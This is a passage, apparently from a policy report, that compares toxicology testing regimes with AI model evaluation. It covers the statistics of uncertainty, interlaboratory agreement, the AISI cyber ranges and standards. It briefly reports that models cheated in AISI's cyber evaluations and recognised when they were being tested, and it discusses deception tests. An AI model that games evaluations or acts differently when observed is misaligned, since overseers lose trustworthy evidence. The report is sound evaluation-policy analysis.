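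Suppose each rabbit has an independent 30% chance of reacting. The household rule would label the chemical an irritant about 48% of the time, so two companies testing it separately would get the same label only about half the time. With three rabbits, the chance of at least one reaction is 66%, so the EPA's rule is more cautious in this case. Neither rule makes the test more reliable, but a company knows before testing which result will lead to which label and can't argue its way out of an unwelcome result afterwards.

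Another response is to use the test only for broad distinctions. *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay* found that mild and moderate results had less than a 50% chance of being repeated. Results were more consistent when the researchers used two broad categories instead of four. A regulator could reasonably rely on such a test to separate corrosive chemicals from harmless ones, but not to rank those in between. Similarly, evaluation scores may distinguish a very weak AI model from a very strong one more reliably than they distinguish models in neighbouring tiers of a developer's risk scale.

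For cancer, regulators mostly treated animal results as a warning without waiting for proof in people. Melnick, Thayer and Bucher (2008) describe frequent disputes over extrapolating from animals to people, but note that national and international health agencies regard tumours in well-conducted animal studies as evidence of a potential human risk. Regulators would otherwise have had to wait decades for cancers to appear among workers and customers.

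This caution could produce false alarms. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process particular to rats, and the label disappeared after 2000.

### What dividing by 100 can and can't do

For harms that seem to have a safe dose, regulators allow for uncertainty with arithmetic. Suppose 5 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day is the highest dose at which a long rat study found no harm. Toxicologists divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

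5 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg/kg a day

For a person who weighs 60 kg, the limit is 0.05 × 60 = 3 mg a day.

Two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the factor of 100 in 1954, largely as a rule of thumb. Later research gave it some support. Small animals tend to clear chemicals from their bodies faster than people do, relative to their weight, and researchers can measure how much clearance varies from person to person. A tenfold allowance for each covers most of these differences for many chemicals.

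The factors can't correct a study that tested for the wrong harm. If nobody checked whether the chemical causes birth defects, 3 mg might be a thousand times too much, and data on how rats and people process chemicals wouldn't reveal that. In AI terms, this is a problem of construct validity, which a margin does little to fix.

The starting figure of 5 mg is also uncertain. If the study had ten animals at that dose and none fell ill, the true rate of illness could still be as high as 26%, just as an AI model that fails ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate that high. Small studies tend to miss effects and so produce higher "no-effect" doses. A company with a weak study could therefore get a higher limit than one with a thorough study.

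Toxicologists developed the benchmark dose to stop rewarding companies for running small studies. They fit a curve to all the results, estimate the dose that would cause a small effect, such as illness in an extra 10% of animals, and base the limit on the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. A small study has a wider interval with a lower bottom end, so the limit is stricter. The company can get a higher limit by collecting better data.

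Regulators may also add a factor of up to 10 when an important study is missing, which could cut the limit in the example from 3 mg to as little as 0.3 mg. Since 1996, US pesticide law has required an extra factor of 10 to protect children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. The EU's Code also calls for AI developers to use safety margins, but it doesn't specify how much larger the margin should be when a test is missing or imprecise.

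For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, regulators usually assume that no dose is completely safe. They often draw a straight line from the animal result down to zero. If 10 mg/kg a day causes extra tumours in 10% of animals, the line gives one extra case in 100,000 at 0.001 mg/kg a day. Confirming that figure by experiment would take too many animals to be feasible. Regulators can defend the straight line as a policy for dealing with ignorance, but the figure it gives is not a measured risk.

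### Fraud and the rules on records

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, was one of the largest companies testing chemicals for American manufacturers. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of its results. Investigators found that staff had invented data and that animals recorded as dead reappeared in later records. Regulators in the United States and Canada had to re-examine products they had approved based on the laboratory's studies, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former officials of fraud.

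The FDA responded with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules, which took effect in 1979. They require a written plan before a study begins, a named person in charge, a quality unit separate from the staff doing the work, and an archive of raw data that inspectors can examine. GLP made fraud much harder because a laboratory faking a result has to invent a consistent set of records as well as a final table.

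Following Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) doesn't make a test valid. Two laboratories can follow every rule when testing the same chemical in rabbits' eyes and still get different answers. Similarly, an AI developer can document a faulty benchmark perfectly. But good records let others discover the fault. When US officials tried to calculate how often the eye test misclassifies chemicals, they had to discard studies that lacked results for individual rabbits, and for several of the remaining sources they couldn't establish whether GLP had applied.

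The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own good laboratory practice (GLP) principles in 1981. It also published standard test guidelines, and its members agreed to mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the relevant guideline and GLP, regulators in the others must accept its results, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the same animal tests for each market. Each regulator can still decide what to do about the chemical.

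The standard methods are specific. The EU's *Commission Directive 2004/73/EC* (2004) prescribes applying 0.5 mL of liquid or 0.5 g of solid in the rabbit skin test, normally for four hours. Article 55 of the AI Act prescribes no particular test. Detailed rules make results easier to compare and violations easier to prove, but they also keep companies using the old method until officials agree on a new one, which in chemistry has often taken a long time.

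### How a test gets replaced

The lethal-dose test shows how slow replacing a contested test can be. In 1985 a toxicologist named Bruce proposed an up-and-down procedure, in which staff dose one animal at a time, raising the dose if the last animal survived and lowering it if it died, to find the lethal dose quickly. The OECD adopted a guideline for it in December 2001, according to ICCVAM (2006), a committee of US agencies that evaluates replacement tests. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that the OECD said in late 2000 that it would drop the older procedures. It also reports that other alternatives needed only eight to 14 animals.

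Some companies used fewer animals without waiting for regulators to change their requirements. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Alternatives to Animal Use in Research, Testing, and Education* (1986) describes toxicologists at a New Jersey company who cut the number of animals in their short-term toxicity studies by 48% and reduced the cost of complying with regulations. This was an easy change because the company saved money and still produced the figure regulators wanted.

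Replacing an animal test altogether is harder. Regulators usually want formal validation, in which several laboratories run the new method on the same chemicals, often without knowing which is which. The organisers check whether the laboratories agree and whether the results predict the harm. *Validation of the Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay* (2026) reports a recent validation of a test for whether a chemical reacts with proteins, an early step in skin allergy. Four laboratories tested 20 chemicals and agreed on 17 (85%), above an OECD benchmark of 80%. With so few chemicals, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

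New tests must meet a validation standard that the old ones never had to meet. The rabbit skin test would fail an 80% benchmark for mild and moderate irritants. Using rabbit results as the reference also limits how well a replacement can score. *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation* calculated that at least 11% of the chemicals one database listed as causing serious eye damage could have been classified one category lower purely because of variation within the test. A repeat of the rabbit test would probably fail a requirement of 95% agreement with those classifications.

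The 1986 chapter points out that a new test method needs acceptance from regulators and courts as well as scientists, because testing is part of many regulatory systems and of product liability law. A company that uses an unfamiliar test risks having its application rejected, and it may fare worse in court if a customer is hurt. It may well therefore prefer an old test that everyone knows to be poor.

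### Who has to produce the evidence?

The United States and the EU took opposite approaches. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let manufacturers continue selling roughly 62,000 existing chemicals without testing them. To order tests, the EPA generally had to find first that existing data were insufficient, and that a chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or reached people in large amounts. The EPA therefore needed evidence about a chemical before it could order tests to produce more. Over the next three decades, it required tests on only about 200 of these chemicals. Congress amended the law in 2016 to make it easier for the EPA to order testing.

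The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, makes companies responsible for providing safety data. Under its principle of "no data, no market", a manufacturer or importer must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Larger quantities require more tests. For eye irritation, according to Luechtefeld and colleagues, companies were meant to use laboratory methods without live animals for 1 to 10 tonnes, and the rabbit test was recommended above that.

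President Biden's 2023 AI order was closer to the American approach to chemicals. The EU's AI Code is closer to REACH, but unlike REACH, it has no list of tests.

REACH also produced evidence that one of the tests it relied on was weak, which its drafters may not have foreseen. By the end of 2014, the public files covered at least 9,801 substances and contained more than 326,000 key experimental results. Luechtefeld and colleagues could measure how often repeated eye tests of the same substance disagreed only because so many results were in one place. Many of the tests were old, since the number of eye studies per year peaked around 1985, but their results had been scattered among companies and archives until REACH required companies to submit them. The AI Office could similarly use the results in developers' confidential reports to study how reliable AI evaluations are, although it would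 have to do the analysis itself or let outside researchers see the data.

When checking the registrations it has collected, the European Chemicals Agency has repeatedly found some that lacked required information. Companies had already been selling many of the chemicals in those registrations for years.

### What the contested tests cost

The most obvious harm from toxicity testing was to animals. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that American laboratories used at least 17 million to 22 million animals in 1983, but warned that all such figures were rough. The estimate covers all research and testing, not only toxicity tests. analytica-world's *New test eliminates need for skin irritancy tests on rabbits* reports that one new strategy for testing skin allergies could spare up to 240,000 mice under REACH.

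That article also predicted that a test based on artificial human skin would fully replace rabbits. This hasn't happened for every product, at least in the United States. *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation tests* (2024) notes that pesticides must still go through six tests on mammals, including skin and eye irritation tests and three versions of the lethal-dose test. When Luechtefeld and colleagues examined Draize's eye test, it had changed little in seven decades, and no single method had fully replaced it.

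The hazards that tests missed are harder to count. Thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957, seemed very safe because even large doses didn't kill rodents. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, a harm that the lethal-dose test can't detect. Governments then routinely required medicines to be tested for the risk of birth defects, which was a real improvement, even though it addressed a harm that had already occurred.

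In other cases, nobody was required to test a chemical, or a company withheld what it found. PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, was already on the market when the US law passed in 1976. DuPont later had evidence that it could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA accused the company of failing to report this and other findings, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $16.5 million. The agency could enforce the duty to report without proving how dangerous PFOA was.

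Regulators often couldn't tell how much harm their tests had failed to predict. When officials asked US agencies whether any product had caused severe eye injuries that the rabbit test had failed to predict, the agencies knew of none, but the records were too poor to rule out such injuries. Of an estimated 39,200 chemical eye injuries at work in 1998, about 10,000 involved an unidentified or unspecified chemical, and the figures for the rest didn't include product names.

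### How far the comparison with AI holds

Industrial chemicals are in one respect a closer match for general-purpose AI models than medicines are, because a solvent, like a model, can end up in thousands of products that its maker doesn't control. The better-known comparisons use medicines. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and in 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons for general-purpose models from the FDA's work.

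But a solvent such as benzene has the same structure today as it had in 1985, so a laboratory can repeat an old experiment and researchers can pool results from several decades. AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so most of the models would be obsolete by the time researchers had collected 121 pairs of repeated tests.

A chemical's properties also don't change because it is being tested. The rabbit may paw at its eye and change the dose, but this doesn't alter the chemical itself. Toxicologists can therefore publish their methods in full, whereas AI evaluators who publish their questions risk contamination, because the questions may end up in models' training data.

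AI evaluations have no dose, and this is the most serious difference for anyone who wants to borrow the safety factor. Toxicologists can divide 5 mg by 100 because less of a poison usually does less harm. A developer could divide a score of 40% on a virology test by 100, but the resulting 0.4% wouldn't correspond to any safer way of using the model. The nearest thing to a dose may be the resources someone uses, such as computing time or the number of attempts. A developer could test with ten times the resources it expects an attacker to have, but it would still have no equivalent of the decades of research on how rats differ from people.

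Regulators can also measure and limit how much of a solvent workers inhale, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model will search for whatever the tests overlooked.

These differences are a reason not to copy toxicology's numbers, but a much weaker reason not to copy its procedures. The agencies' advance rules for handling mixed results would work for AI tests too, and several laboratories could run the same evaluation to see whether their results agree. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) may be the easiest to transfer, because an inspector can check whether raw results exist without knowing whether the test was any good. If a developer had kept a record of every failed attempt at a coding benchmark, engineers who later found the faulty questions could correct the old scores and check whether any release decision had depended on them.

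## Can measurement standards make AI evaluations fit for regulation?

Toxicologists who disagree about whether a chemical damages rabbits' eyes can still agree that each rabbit received 0.1 mL of it. They measure volume in the same unit and can check their instruments against more accurate ones. Metrology, the science of measurement, provides the rules that make this possible. Metrologists ask for a defined quantity, a calibrated instrument, a result traceable to a common reference, a stated uncertainty, and agreement between laboratories.

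AI evaluators meet these requirements unevenly. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for CAISI, the US institute, says that many evaluators don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

### What quantity does a score describe?

A metal bar expands when it warms up, so engineers specify its length at 20°C. A model's performance also depends on the conditions, so a useful statement of its ability has to include them. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and tasks similar to those in AISI's set.

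The token budget matters here as much as temperature does for the bar. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The capped figure lets AISI compare models over time, but it understates what they can do. A regulator worried about attackers with more money would need to measure a different quantity.

Benchmark scores can also refer to two different quantities. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's February 2026 statistical guidance, AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A regulator usually wants the second, since an attacker won't ask a model the exact questions in a virology benchmark. But generalized accuracy still covers only questions of the same kind.

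### Calibration without a standard kilogram

A laboratory calibrates its scales by weighing objects of known mass. Another laboratory has compared those objects with more accurate ones, and the chain of comparisons continues up to the definition of the kilogram. Metrologists call this traceability. AI evaluators have no such chain for virology skill because no model has a known amount of it.

Human performance is the usual substitute. AISI rates each cyber task by the time an expert would need, which varies from expert to expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those, so the scale is least reliable at the top, where evaluators place the most dangerous models.

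Evaluators can calibrate graders more easily. Many use one language model to grade another's answers, and they can compare its grades with those of human experts on a sample. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents did not report agreement between raters corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the share for the whole field may be lower. He proposes that any score used to decide a release or sent to a regulator should have a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An official could apply that rule without knowing any virology, but raters who agree perfectly can still all be wrong.

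A downloadable model could serve as a common reference because its weights don't change. If one laboratory gives it a far lower score than the others do, that laboratory's set-up is probably faulty. *Best Practice*, a guide that the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026, similarly recommends that evaluators compare early results with published scores for the same model and investigate large differences. Such a check would catch a faulty set-up but wouldn't show that the test measures the right thing.

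### How uncertain is a score of 60%?

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 virology questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 7 percentage points, so it runs from 53% to 67%.

Now suppose the questions come in 40 groups of five, with each group about one experiment. A model that misunderstands an experiment will tend to get several of its questions wrong. If the correlation within groups is 0.5, the variance of the score increases by a factor of

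1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The interval widens by a factor of √3, to about 12 points each way, or from 48% to 72%. The 200 questions contain only as much information as 67 independent ones. A developer with a risk threshold of 70% could use the first formula, but not the second, to report that its model is clearly below the threshold, even though the model's answers are the same in both cases.

Both calculations treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool. If a regulator cares only about the score on those exact questions, the choice of questions adds no error, and the simple formula makes the interval too wide. NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the AI models together. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions.

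The same method can help evaluators decide whether to spend their budget on adding questions or repeating existing ones. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of problems, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when they repeated a question but did much better on some questions than on others, so evaluators could reduce uncertainty in the average score mainly by adding questions. The models were less consistent when they repeated a logic problem, so repeating questions would help more there.

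Good practice can also widen an interval. Like AISI in its first year, the Network's members want evaluators to tune prompts and score models on separate questions. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. With 200 questions, that leaves 40 to 60 for scoring, and a result of 60% then carries an uncertainty of 12 to 15 points even if the questions are independent. The wider interval is worth accepting because a narrow one around an inflated score would mislead a regulator more, but developers would need larger question banks.

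When evaluators combine several results into one score, they also have to carry the uncertainty in those results through each step of the calculation. NIST (2025) still listed this as work in progress for CoRIx, its own composite index.

### Three runs in ten, then six

Evaluators get far fewer results when each attempt takes hours. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, which no earlier model had done in any run. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

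| Version of Mythos Preview | Runs finished | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The success rate apparently doubled, but the two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%. Intervals can overlap even when the models really differ, so evaluators should also calculate an interval for the difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this for AI evaluations in general. Here the difference is 30 percentage points, with an interval from about −12 to +60. If both versions were equally capable, nine successes in 20 runs would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

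Readers could easily mistake noise for progress in the figures for GPT-5.5 on the same range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first result as 2 successes in 10 runs. AISI's later post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change. This difference of one run raises the success rate by 50%.

The newer version of Mythos Preview was probably better, because it also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs. No model had finished that range before. AISI gets more information from each run by counting completed steps. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the steps aren't independent, because a model that gets stuck early may never reach the later ones.

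A few runs are enough to compare two models when the difference is large. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, Engadget reports. That puts its true success rate at 78% or more with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. More runs would hardly change the comparison, and they wouldn't settle whether the result applies to real companies, since every run would use the same unusual network. Help Net Security notes that the network had no cloud identity services or real users, and that AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation.

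### Would another laboratory get the same result?

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same object and compare their results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the EU, the UK, the US and seven other countries, has started something similar. In February 2025 its members published a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). An exercise on AI agents followed in July, and its subjects included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

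The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, published under the Network's former name, describes 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 agent tasks. The members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which were sensible choices because other laboratories can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

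For a regulator, the most useful result of such an exercise is how far the laboratories disagree. Suppose three laboratories give one model the same 200 questions and get scores of 52%, 60% and 68%. Each would report an uncertainty of about 7 points, based on the number of questions. Because all three used the same questions, the disagreement must come from their set-ups or from inconsistency in the model's answers. A regulator who read only one of the reports would be too confident in its score.

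The Network's members describe several ways set-ups can differ. A company that hosts a model may compress its weights or limit how much text it can handle. Answers can vary even at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove randomness. Testers may also choose different graders or let the model reason for longer. In one study Caban cites, an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

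Independent teams agree on some broader findings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The two organisations used different tasks, so their agreement supports the trend but can't show whether they would give the same model the same score.

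AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and, according to AISI, found that it trails the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Regulators would learn more about the reliability of such evaluations if the two institutes tested a model separately and published both results before discussing them.

### What the new guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked readers which practices were established and which were only emerging, a sign that little in this field is settled.

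The Network's guide for outside evaluators builds on that draft. It recommends that they define what they want to measure, explain why the test measures it, inspect questions by hand where possible, and report uncertainty. It also recommends that they keep full logs, record every setting they tried, and report any sign that the model recognised the test. Inspecting questions by hand could have exposed some of the faulty coding tests that developers relied on for months.

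But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming, agent evaluations, expert assessments, tests of a model's tendencies and uplift studies, although it points readers to other guidance on some of these. It also leaves out how to build a new test and how to interpret a result. It made sense for the members to begin with automated tests, because new evaluators are likely to run these first. However, a regulator deciding whether a model's biological risk is acceptable mostly needs help with the subjects they left out. AISI (2026) reports that members were still discussing open questions about evaluating agents when they met in Seoul in July.

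The guide also shows why one fixed test procedure wouldn't suit every legal duty. Evaluators who compare models should score all the answers by the same criteria. But if they want to find out what each model can do, using the same prompt for every model can be a mistake, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another. A developer that has to rule out a dangerous capability needs the best prompt for its own model, even if this makes the score harder to compare with a rival's.

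A footnote in the guide links it to Appendix 3 of the EU's Code. Since the EU belongs to the Network, the AI Office could cite the guide when it judges whether a developer's methods are state of the art. It could, for instance, object to a model report that omits a benchmark score's uncertainty interval or the number of attempts, without having to decide what the score implies about danger.

A harmonised European standard would have more legal force than the guide or the Code. Under Article 55, a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write such standards at the Commission's request. The Commission's 2023 request concerned "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes recruitment software, so the resulting standards would not give the AI Office a standard test of whether a model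 can help with biological weapons. The bodies also missed their original deadline of April 2025.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

The most serious objection to relying on metrology is that a test can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Caban describes an audit of agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Any laboratory could repeat that test and get the same 38%, with a narrow interval and perfect agreement between graders.

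The problem is subtler with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, which uses the US institute's newest name, reports that the best of roughly 30 models scored about 67%. If the questions are independent, the uncertainty in that score would be only about 4 points. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much help a novice can get from a model, but DualChem, like other question sets, measures only the model's answers.

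Caban tries to put the problem into a formula. He multiplies the validity of the tasks, the simulated environment and the grading:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the three stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. He calls this a heuristic, and it isn't suitable for correcting scores, because the stages may share errors and he could not find a measured value for the third stage in any of the benchmarks he examined. The formula is still a useful warning against inspecting only the grading, because flawless grading can't restore signal lost to a badly chosen task.

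Metrologists partly address this problem by periodically checking a cheap instrument against a better one. Occasional laboratory trials with novices could provide that check for question sets. Regulators would need several trials, because one or two on older models would leave them mostly guessing how a model's score relates to how much it helps a novice.

### Keeping the questions secret

Standards usually work best when they are public, but a public AI test is open to contamination, because its contents can end up in a model's training data. Physical references don't have this problem, since publishing the mass of a weight doesn't change that mass.

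As a compromise, Esposito and Zhang suggest making the procedures public and keeping the questions secret. NIST launched such a programme in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Experts submit datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests with common metrics in a closed environment. Scale also held back DualChem's data. NIST's programme began with quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet offer regulators a test for each of the dangers they care about.

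Private questions need protection every time an evaluator uses them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. Running the model in the evaluator's environment avoids this, but the developer must then hand over the model's weights or install them in a secure facility. The developer could instead promise by contract to delete the questions, but an outsider would find it hard to verify the deletion.

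A secret test bank would need independent experts to inspect its questions for faults under confidentiality rules. Its operators could also publish questions after retiring them, which would let outsiders check old results, though not the current test.

### Standards with an expiry date

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and "it was solved the first time we used it", according to staff quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Committees tend to work more slowly. The Network took 20 months from its founding in November 2024 to complete its first best-practice guide. If a committee wrote a particular cyber range into a standard, the leading models might all pass it before the standard came into force.

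An early standard could also keep a poor method in use, as happened in toxicology, where regulators kept requiring tests long after their faults were known. Once developers have built their processes around an approved test, they have a financial reason to resist a better one. This risk would be greater under a harmonised EU standard, because a developer that passed an outdated test could claim a presumption of conformity.

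Standards for how tests are run would stay useful longer than standards for what tests contain. Rules on recording settings, keeping tuning questions separate from scoring questions and stating uncertainty apply to this year's models and probably to the next generation's. In August 2026 NIST published a draft framework of this kind, TEVV-Athlon. ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

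A developer can carefully follow a purely procedural standard while using an easy test. Regulators would therefore still need to approve some tests for specific dangers, and each approval should have an expiry date. A fixed date alone is too crude, because if the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about sixfold during a one-year approval. It would be better to end an approval as soon as several leading models pass nearly all of the test, and on the expiry date at the latest. The regulator would also have to fund a replacement test in advance, or developers would have a duty to test with no approved test to use.

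### Which evaluations could a regulator use now?

| Type of evaluation | What it could support now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets with private, checked questions | Comparing models and choosing which ones need closer testing | Evidence linking scores to harm |
| Agent tasks with a clear end point | Showing that a model has a capability under stated conditions | More runs, realistic conditions and checks for cheating |
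| Uplift studies | Estimating how much particular models help particular groups of people | Larger and faster trials |
| Red-teaming of safeguards | Finding specific faults that a developer must repair | A defined range of attacks from which to estimate a failure rate |
| Tests of tendencies such as deception | Giving a regulator reasons to ask further questions | An agreed quantity, and a correction for models that recognise the test |

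Question sets are closest to regulatory use if the regulator only needs to compare models, because evaluators already know how to calculate the uncertainty in the scores and the guidance covers question sets best. Cyber tasks are further along for deciding whether a danger is present. In Zero Energy, for example, a model had to recover the password hash of one administrator account, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was good enough. Evaluators still need to read the logs, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

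Uplift studies measure something close to what the law addresses, but they are too slow to run for every release. A regulator could require one when a model scores above a threshold on the question sets.

Tests of a model's tendencies are furthest from regulatory use. Evaluators would first have to agree on how to define a rate of deception, since the rate depends on the situations they put the model in. They would also have to correct for evaluation awareness, and the Network's members say that measuring awareness a model doesn't express is still an open research problem.
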